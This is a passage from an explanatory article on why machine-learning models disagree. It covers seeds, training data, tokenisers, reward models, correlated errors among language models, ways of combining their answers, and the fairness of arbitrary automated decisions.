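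Three of the datasets were tables of measurements of spoken letters (ISOLET), handwritten digits and simulated waveforms. The models for these were small networks with two hidden layers. The other two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, contain small images, and the model for these was ResNet-20, a convolutional network. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, at the smallest batch size. The last column uses Jordan's formula to estimate what the spread would be if all the models were equally good on new examples.

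| Dataset | Starting weights | Data order | Dropout | All three | Expected from test-set noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Waveform | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Different starting weights produced models that really differed in quality on ISOLET, but test-set noise alone could explain nearly all the spread in accuracy on the images. The image accuracies are therefore no reason to prefer one run to another.

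The models' individual answers differed more than their accuracies. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the highest ambiguity, about as much as varying all three sources together. This is good evidence that starting weights were the main cause of disagreement there. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50%, even though every pool averaged roughly 86% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, it was typically below 20% and differed little between the sources.

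An image counts as ambiguous even if only one model gives a different answer, so a figure of 50% can be less alarming than it sounds. Suppose each model independently has a 2% chance of giving an unusual answer to an image. Two models then disagree about 4% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 models gives an unusual answer is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%. With ten models it is 18%. Ambiguity figures from pools of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and someone who plans to replace one model with another will usually learn more from the disagreement rate.

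Apicella and colleagues also found that larger Rashomon sets did not necessarily mean more disagreement. On the tabular data, changing the data order or dropout left more models within the accuracy tolerance than changing the starting weights did, but those models mostly gave the same answers, while the models with different starting weights disagreed more. This finding concerns sets from different sources of randomness, because adding a model to a given set can never lower its ambiguity. A developer therefore can't estimate disagreement by counting the runs that reach a good score.

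To check whether 100 models were enough, Apicella and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from their pools and calculated the share of models within the tolerance. The median standard deviation of that share was 9.7 percentage points with samples of ten models, 4.6 with 50 and 3.2 with 100. This supports using 100 models to estimate the size of a Rashomon set. The check doesn't cover ambiguity, which can keep rising as the pool grows to include rare models that disagree with the rest. They also caution that 100 may not be enough for other measures or datasets.

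Models that give the same answer may also base it on different inputs. Apicella and colleagues took pairs of such models and compared the features that several explanation methods ranked as most influential. If each model has ten top features and they share six, the overlap is 60%. On the tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights differed. This could matter to an insurer that has to explain its decisions to customers, although the explanation methods don't prove how a network reached its answer.

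The experiment can't show whether starting weights matter less for images in general or only for ResNet-20, because it used ResNet-20 for every image dataset and a different design for every tabular one. The pools that varied only data order or only dropout also shared a single set of starting weights. Those weights may have been slightly worse than typical for the waveform data, where both pools averaged 83.2% at the smallest batch size, compared with 84.5% for the pool with varied starting weights. Repeating the experiment with several sets of starting weights would show how much this choice affected the results. To reproduce a particular model, a developer should record the seed for each source of randomness separately, along with the software and hardware.

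### Seeds in language models

Pretraining a language model 100 times would cost far too much for most researchers, so the evidence comes from fewer and smaller models. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original Pythia models, this gives ten seeds per size. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches, so their effects can't be separated in this study.

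Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5 by the end of training. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). On questions with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose different answers 37.5% of the time. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000 of 143,000, perhaps because the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers.

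Two of the 410-million-parameter models were clearly worse than the rest, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. When one run disagrees with all the others, a developer should look for such a spike before attributing the disagreement to the data or design. Statistics of the parameters also became unusual in these two runs well before their scores fell, but they reliably predicted the final score only after at least 120,000 steps, too late to save much of the compute used by a bad run.

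In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five of the seeds at each size to find out which words cause the disagreement. They compared the models' next-token probabilities using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose one model gives "Paris" 0.9 and "London" 0.1, while another gives each 0.5. Encoding words drawn from the first model takes an average of 0.47 bits per word with that model's probabilities and 1 bit with the second model's. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits, and would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

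The models went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models output | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Probabilities that match overall word frequency | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Probabilities that begin to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Increasingly accurate predictions from context | Rises slowly in larger models |

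The average loss fell throughout, even while the models' predictions moved apart. The smallest models ended about as different from each other as they had started. Larger models became more alike in the final phase, but the study only goes up to 410 million parameters, so the trend may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

Agreement was highest for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of". It was much lower for nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the models were less alike at the end of training than at the start. Two chatbots trained with different seeds may therefore write similar sentences but give different names or dates. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only 4,662 tokens of English text, so their results are a better guide to where to look for disagreements between large chatbots than to how often they occur.

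Starting weights can come from earlier training instead of being random. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) gave some models a short warm-up on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. They then trained each warmed-up model and its comparison model with the same settings and text, so the two differed only in their starting weights. A warm-up on sequences of matching brackets raised average test scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points, depending on model size. A warm-up on removing repeated items from sequences lowered the scores of models with 3 billion parameters by 7.2 points.

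The bracket warm-up still helped after 100 billion tokens of pretraining, with gains of 1.2 and 1.6 points on two sources of text. This is evidence that ordinary training doesn't always erase the effect of the starting weights. It doesn't show that two random starts would differ as much, because the warm-up had already trained these weights. Most configurations were run only once, and a control warm-up on ordinary text changed scores by −0.2 to +0.4 points on average, so the 7.2-point loss is much more convincing than the smaller gains.

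### Training data

Even if a developer fixes every seed, the labels contain some luck. A borrower with a 20% risk of missing a payment either misses one or doesn't, and the training data record only what happened. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, propose a way to measure how much this luck affects each person's prediction:

1. Train a model and record its probability for each person.
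2. Draw a new label for each person using that probability.
3. Retrain the model on the new labels with the same method.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate the variance of each person's predicted probability.

George and colleagues call this variance "regret". In a simple case where a model estimates each group separately, it is approximately *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the group's probability and *n* is its size. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 ordinary car claims and 20 classic-car claims, with a fraud rate of 20% in each group. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.3 percentage points for ordinary cars and 8.9 for classic cars. Chance differences in another year's claims could therefore change a classic-car owner's predicted risk considerably, even if the owner and the method stayed the same.

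They applied the method to about 13 million American home loans, using a classifier made of many small decision trees. For 98% of the loans, the variance was below 0.0001, a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest variance was 0.022, a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. The remaining 2% is roughly 200,000 loans or more. People with a recorded late payment were more likely to be among the unstable cases.

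The method treats the first model's probabilities as correct, so it can underestimate the instability. In a test with known probabilities, it usually underestimated the instability for a few very small groups in a banking dataset. George and colleagues found that labeling high-variance cases improved the model faster than labeling randomly chosen ones in two of three datasets. An insurer with unstable predictions for classic cars could therefore start by investigating more classic-car claims.

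Duplicates and wrong labels need a different test. Suppose four of the 20 classic-car claims are fraudulent, and a software fault adds five extra copies of one of them. The data then contain nine fraudulent claims out of 25, or 36% instead of 20%. If a clerk instead records one honest claim as fraudulent, the rate rises to 25%. The duplicates move the estimate by nearly twice the standard deviation due to chance, while the wrong label moves it by about half. Redrawing labels from the faulty model would not reveal either mistake, because the new labels would have the same inflated rate. The insurer has to remove the copies or correct a sample of labels instead, then retrain with the same seeds.

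For language models, the choice of text can matter much more than the seed. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the words in a training collection match those in a test. They calculated the average number of bits needed to encode each word of the test using the collection's word frequencies. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words of the collection takes about 10 bits, and one that makes up one in 4,000 takes about 12. Among the collections they compared, those with a lower average for a test generally produced models that scored higher on it.

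They then selected the 20% of documents that best matched seven chosen tests and trained models on 70 billion tokens of this text. They trained other models on the same amount of randomly selected text from the same collection. The table gives average accuracy for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with the standard deviation across three training seeds.

| Parameters | Tests | Random documents | Selected documents | Gain |
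|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | the seven used for selection | 59.12% ± 0.41 | 61.85% ± 0.15 | 2.73 points |
| 1.34 billion | four others | 42.60% ± 1.06 | 43.40% ± 0.29 | 0.80 points |
| 3.33 billion | the seven used for selection | 62.80% ± 0.09 | 64.64% ± 0.21 | 1.84 points |
| 3.33 billion | four others | 44.85% ± 0.49 | 45.61% ± 0.27 | 0.76 points |

On the seven tests, the gains are several times larger than the spread between seeds. On the other four, the smaller model's gain is less than one standard deviation of the random-document runs, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown the opposite result. The selection method used the words of the seven tests, so the results on those tests probably overstate the benefit for a developer who doesn't know which questions users will ask.

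Leaked test questions could have produced a similar gain, so Kim and colleagues removed documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a test, repeated the selection and retrained the smaller model on another collection. The gain fell from 4.13 points to 3.40, so leaked questions don't explain most of it. But the study compares accuracy, not individual answers. It also covers mainly base models, so we don't know how much of the difference would remain after post-training.

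### Architecture and tokeniser

To test the effect of architecture, a developer has to train both designs on the same data, with several seeds for each, since the seed can matter as much as the design. A larger model uses more computation per token, so training it on the same amount of text takes more computation. Before looking at the results, the developer should decide whether to hold the amount of text or the amount of computation equal.

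Different tokenisers make it hard even to measure a disagreement. Suppose one model treats "Harwick" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.02. Another splits it into two tokens, giving "Har" a probability of 0.05 and "wick" a probability of 0.6 after "Har". The second model's probability for the whole word, split this way, is 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03, so comparing 0.02 with 0.05 would exaggerate the difference. For this reason, Fehlauer and colleagues couldn't use their measure on models with different tokenisers, although they mention converting the probabilities to whole words or bytes as a possible solution.

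If a user suspects that two models disagree because of their tokenisers, they can change the spelling, spacing or number format of a question without changing its meaning. If the disagreement disappears when "12000" becomes "12,000", the way the models split numbers is a plausible cause, but one form may also have been more common in a model's training text. To isolate the tokeniser's effect, a developer would need to train two models on the same documents, with only the tokeniser differing between them.

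### Rater preferences and reward models

If two base models give similar probabilities to the same set of answers but the finished chatbots disagree, post-training is the likely cause. One common method asks people, called raters, which of two answers they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

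1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the final probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose A and B start out equally likely. With β = 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B becomes 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

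If another developer hires raters of whom only 40% prefer A, then with β = 0.1 that developer's model gives B 98% of the time. The two chatbots disagree on nearly every attempt, even though both groups of raters were divided and the base models were identical. Real training only approximates this formula, but the example shows why a chatbot's consistent answer isn't evidence of a consensus among its raters.

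A developer can separate these causes by having both groups of raters judge the same pairs of answers, then scoring those pairs with both reward models. If the raters agree but the scores don't, the cause is how the reward models learned or generalised from the ratings. If the scores agree too, the penalty's strength or another part of post-training may be responsible. To see how much the reward models affect the final answers, the developer can train copies of one base model, each with a different reward model, using the same β and several seeds.

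Outsiders usually can't run these experiments on commercial chatbots. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) instead asked models from different developers to describe prominent and controversial people from recent history. They compared the moral judgements in the descriptions and found differences between Western and non-Western models. They also found that the same model could give different judgements in English and Chinese.

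Their comparison is good evidence that the choice of chatbot and language can affect answers to contested questions. It doesn't show which training choice is responsible, because the developers used different text, tokenisers, designs, raters and instructions. A chatbot may favour a view because its developer intended it to, or because of the newspapers and websites in its training text. Comparing languages within one chatbot is more controlled because the parameters stay the same, but a difference could still come from the training text in each language or from post-training that used mostly one of them.

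### Matching symptoms to tests

The pattern of a disagreement often suggests which cause to test first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One saved model gives different answers to identical text | Sampling or server batch size | Set the temperature to zero, then run requests one at a time |
| Answers change when a model moves to another service | Added instructions, precision or software version | Send the same full prompt and match the precision and software |
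| Retrained copies score the same but differ on individual cases | Starting weights, data order or dropout | Retrain with one source of randomness varied at a time |
| One copy is much worse than the rest | An unstable training run | Look for spikes in the loss and retrain with new seeds |
| Predictions are unstable for a small group | Too few labels | Redraw the labels and retrain, then collect more real ones |
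| Predictions for a group are stable but wrong | Label errors or duplicates | Relabel a sample, remove copies and retrain with the same seeds |
| Models differ mainly on names and other rare words | Little training text about those words, which leaves more to the seed | Compare disagreement for common and rare words across seeds |
| Models differ across a whole subject | Different sources of text | Exchange the sources and retrain with several seeds |
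| Answers change with spelling, spacing or number format | Tokeniser | Rewrite the input, then retrain with another tokeniser if possible |
| Base models agree but finished chatbots don't | Raters, reward model or penalty strength | Score the same answers with both reward models, then post-train one base model with each |

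## What agreement between models shows and how to combine their answers

Two models may both classify a claim as fraudulent because it is, or because they were trained on the same mislabelled claims. The more often they make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose two classifiers each get 10% of yes/no claims wrong and disagree on 10% of claims. By the formula for the disagreement rate, both are wrong on 5% of claims. They agree on 90% of claims and are both right on 85%, so an answer they agree on is right 85/90, or 94.4%, of the time. In general, if each has error *e* and their disagreement rate is *d*,

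accuracy when they agree = (1 − *e* − *d*/2) / (1 − *d*)

If the same two classifiers disagreed on only 2% of claims, a shared answer would be right 90.8% of the time, hardly more often than one classifier's answer alone. If they disagreed on 20%, the most possible given their error rates, every shared answer would be right. When two models rarely disagree, their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond one model's answer.

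The accuracy of a majority vote also depends on how the models' errors overlap. Three independent models that are each right 80% of the time are all right with probability 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. If the three models share every error, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as each model alone. The majority can also be less accurate than each model. Suppose each model gets 20 of 100 claims wrong, and each pair shares ten mistakes that the third model doesn't make. The majority is then wrong on 30 claims, so its accuracy is 70%.

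A common summary of shared error is the correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always err together. If *n* models have errors with variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

because the sum of the errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv* each, and averaging divides the total by *n*<sup>2</sup>. With *m* independent models the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

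*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 1.7. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same variance formula to argue that extra voters alone don't guarantee a more reliable majority.

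But the effective number doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be. In the example where the majority scored 70%, each pair of models has a correlation of 0.375, so the effective number is 1.7. Suppose instead that all three models make the same ten mistakes and each makes ten more that the others don't. Every pair shares ten mistakes, as before, so the correlation and the effective number are the same. But the majority is wrong only on the ten claims that all three get wrong, so it scores 90%.

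### How often real models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on the HELM questions, averaged over pairs of models. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

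Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Like Cohen's kappa, it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

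Using one model to grade another can bias the results. Across nine graders, Goel and colleagues found that models similar to the grader got higher marks, even after allowing for accuracy. When Qwen2.5-72B graded written answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

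Part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose every model answers the easy half of a test correctly and has an independent 60% chance of getting each question in the other half right. Each model is then right 80% of the time overall, and any two have an error correlation of 0.25, even though their errors on the harder half are independent.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method that estimates how difficult each question is. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 one.) Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if they all share a misconception about it. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation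 fell to the level of noise, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the HELM data can't settle the matter, while the more varied Hugging Face models form clusters that seem to follow their origins.

Whether difficulty or shared training causes the correlation hardly matters to someone who only wants to combine answers. On the easy and hard questions above, a majority vote of three independent models gets all the easy ones and 64.8% of the hard ones right. The average is 82.4%, far below 89.6%.

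The newest models seem to share a larger part of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Five small open models, each with two different prompts, made ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten count as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item hardly changed the correlations among the leading models, but what is hard for a small model may not be hard for a large one.

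Wrong labels could account for much of the 0.56. Suppose 4% of the reference labels are wrong, and two judges that make no other errors in common both measure 92% accurate. The test then counts both judges as wrong on nearly all the mislabelled items, which alone gives a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random had little effect on their result for the ten small judges. But those judges were wrong 37% of the time, so a few bad labels would matter much less for them than for judges with an 8% error rate.

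Combining models from different companies probably helps, but not much. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports correlations of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families for 17 models that answer questions about images. Among the leading models in *LLMs as a Jury*, being from different companies made almost no difference to the correlation. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered it to 0.07, but a majority vote of 11 models from both groups was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

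Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions about future events, and cites earlier work that found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. The human figure comes from different questions, so the comparison is rough.

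### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Many requests to a chatbot have no right answer, so researchers have to compare the responses with each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They used another model to turn each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured the cosine similarity between lists (1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated). The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

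These numbers need a higher baseline than the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by responses to unrelated requests, because two writers who answer the same request will use many of the same words even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect from the original responses. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, which the original paper had treated as a sign of convergence.

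The criticism reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of the original responses that Schaeffer and colleagues examined and in 80.5% of a new set from 15 models. They reject the original description of two main clusters, rivers and weavers, because weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original responses. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

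People have also called time a river since antiquity. Neither study compared the models with human writers, so we can't tell whether the models are less varied. Users can ask for more variety. Telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified, although the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. If four out of five chatbots suggest the same business name, the name is common, which is a reason to avoid it.

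### Converging on the world or on the same data

Models can resemble each other internally as well as in their answers. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even when their architectures, training data and types of input differ. The researchers named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what we see reflects a deeper reality.

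One way to test whether two models represent things similarly is to give an image model 1,000 photographs and a language model their captions. For each photograph, a researcher finds the ten others that the image model represents most similarly, then does the same for its caption in the language model. If four of the ten match, the score is 0.4. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the score rises as models become more capable.

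*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity holds only for this kind of nearest-neighbour score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle which photograph goes with which caption, many times over, recalculate the score each time, and count only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produce.

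After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared on global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items, while the nearest-neighbour agreement remained. Models increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about how close they are. This supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, that models learn similar local relationships.

Even perfect agreement between representations wouldn't show that the models had converged on the world. People choose what to photograph and what to mention in captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests the more modest reading that models converge on the structure that generates their observations. For web data, that structure includes people's habits and mistakes. If 69 websites copied the wrong birthday for Anna Berg,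 models from several companies may all give that date.

If models converge on an accurate picture of the world, that would explain why better models share more right answers, but not why they choose the same wrong option when they fail. Shared training text could explain those shared errors, as could a misleading question or a wrong answer key. To separate these causes, a researcher could check the key, reword the questions, and train models on data that different people collected by different methods. Checking a single answer still requires an independent source, such as the register office.

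### What to do when models disagree

If the models' answers are numbers, a user can average them. Suppose three models predict that a repair will cost £900, £1,000 and £1,400, and the bill is £1,200. The average prediction, £1,100, has a squared error of 10,000. The individual predictions have squared errors of 90,000, 40,000 and 40,000, which average 56,667. The difference, 46,667, equals the average squared distance of the predictions from £1,100.

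This works for any set of predictions. Write *f<sub>i</sub>* for a model's prediction, *f̄* for the average of all *M* predictions and *y* for the actual value. Each error splits into two parts:

*f<sub>i</sub>* − *y* = (*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*) + (*f̄* − *y*)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus 2(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*)(*f̄* − *y*). When we average over the models, this last term vanishes, because the distances from the average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

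(*f̄* − *y*)<sup>2</sup> = (1/*M*) Σ(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *y*)<sup>2</sup> − (1/*M*) Σ(*f<sub>i</sub>* − *f̄*)<sup>2</sup>

The squared error of the average is the members' mean squared error minus their spread, so averaging is never worse in expectation than picking a member at random, though it can be worse than using the best member. The identity also holds for probabilities if fraud counts as 1 and an honest claim as 0. Adding a bad model to increase the spread helps only if the spread grows by more than the mean squared error.

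If all three models had predicted £1,000, the spread would be zero and averaging would give the same prediction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models that made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently, so averaging them removed that variation. But different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same items. In one set of results, averaging all 15 models didn't reduce this bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9.

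A **deep ensemble** averages the predicted probabilities of perhaps five copies of one neural network, each trained with a different random seed. The mistakes that depend on the seed partly cancel. If a customer's predicted fraud risk varies between runs with a standard deviation of nine percentage points, averaging five independent runs reduces the standard deviation to about four. A wide spread between the copies' predictions can also indicate unfamiliar inputs, such as the ObjectNet photographs on which the ResNet-50 copies often disagreed.

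An ensemble of five models takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single model, and it keeps any error that comes from the data. It can also make some frequent mistakes almost certain. Most of Jordan's runs classified one difficult image correctly and another wrongly. A vote among many runs would almost always get the first image right, but it would almost always get the second wrong if the failing runs chose the same wrong category.

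**Voting** suits models that give labels and are about equally accurate. It can be much less accurate than the best single model when the others make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the majority was sometimes wrong even when another model was right. In *LLMs as a Jury*, panels of equally strong frontier models gained little from voting on two difficult tests, with changes between −0.8 and +3.6 percentage points.

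Counting each vote separately also makes weak evidence look strong. Ten judges who compare two systems on 100 items produce 1,000 votes but have seen only 100 items. In one simulation by Hossain and colleagues, treating the votes as independent gave a significant difference in 79% of samples, and counting each item once gave one in 52%.

**Choosing by stress test** makes sense when one model may suit the new inputs better than the others. The insurer could do this with labelled claims from its new app, and use the same claims to check whether a vote beats the best model. More elaborate voting rules may not be worth the effort. Hossain and colleagues let a program choose between a plain majority and three other rules on eight sets of factual claims, and it chose the plain majority every time.

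**Abstaining and asking a person** means sending the cases on which models disagree to someone who can check them. Take the two classifiers that each have a 10% error rate and disagree on 10% of claims. Out of 1,000 claims, an investigator checks the 100 on which they disagree. If the investigator gets 95 of those right, the insurer makes five errors there and 50 on the claims where the classifiers agree, compared with 100 using one classifier alone. If the classifiers disagree on only 2% of claims, the investigator checks 20 and gets one wrong, but 90 shared errors go unchecked. The insurer should therefore also send the investigator a random sample of claims on which the classifiers agree, since nothing else in this system would reveal the shared errors.

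| Option | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Numbers or probabilities from models of similar quality | Keeps any error the models share |
| Vote | Labels from equally accurate models with different mistakes | Can do worse than the best model |
| Choose by stress test | New kinds of input for which labels are available | A small test may pick a winner by luck |
| Abstain | Cases where a wrong answer costs more than no answer | Misses errors on which the models agree |
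| Ask a person | Cases where someone can obtain evidence the models lack | Takes time, and the person can be wrong too |

### Arbitrary decisions about people

Suppose a classifier flags an honest customer's claim, and the insurer delays payment for two months. Another classifier with the same accuracy, trained with a different seed, would not have flagged it. Has the insurer wronged the customer by choosing the first classifier?

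One argument is that the insurer can't justify the decision to this customer. It can point to the classifier's accuracy, but that is an equally good reason to use the other classifier. Black, Raghavan and Barocas discussed this problem in *Model Multiplicity* (2022). They also saw an opportunity in it, because a developer with many equally accurate models can choose one that treats groups more equally.

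The insurer could reply that every classifier makes mistakes, that switching to the other one would spare this customer but delay someone else, and that people often accept a lottery when there is no better way to choose. But a fair lottery is for people who are equally deserving, and an honest customer deserves prompt payment more than a fraudster does. A lottery also gives people a new chance each time, while one random seed may decide all of a customer's claims until the insurer retrains. The complaint seems strongest when the insurer could have cheaply trained a few more models to find the conflict and sent disputed claims to an investigator, but didn't.

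Creel and Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrariness alone usually isn't a moral problem, but becomes one when many organisations use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, because a person may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. A job applicant whom one firm rejects arbitrarily can apply to another, but if that firm uses the same model, it will probably reject them too.

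Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people and 75% would get none. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so their exclusion was not necessarily arbitrary.

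Whether one shared model is worse depends on which outcome is measured. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so the number of people hired could hardly change. A shared model was bad for the firms, because its mistakes affected all of them and the best applicants were less likely to find a job. But the applicants who were hired ended up at firms they liked more, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

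A shared model also made applying to more firms less useful. When firms chose at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. The simulation treats each round of hiring separately, so it can't show what happens to someone the shared model ranks low year after year.

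## Running a saved model on new inputs and replacing it

A firm that adopts a hiring model will use it on next year's applicants, and nobody can know in advance which of them would do the job well. The firm's main evidence is the model's accuracy on past applicants held out from training. Even if nobody used those applicants to choose the model, this accuracy is a reliable guide to how the model will do on new applicants only if they come from the same source.

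That condition often fails. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a low test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the same distribution. The distribution is how often each kind of input occurs with each answer. When the distribution in use differs from the one in training, researchers call the difference a distribution shift.

Held-out accuracy is also an average. A classifier that gets 152 of 160 car claims and 28 of 40 home claims right scores 90% overall but only 70% on home claims. If home claims grow from a fifth of the total to half, its overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though its accuracy on each kind of claim hasn't changed.

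### What can change between training and use

If *x* is an input and *y* is its answer, we can write the probability of the pair in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

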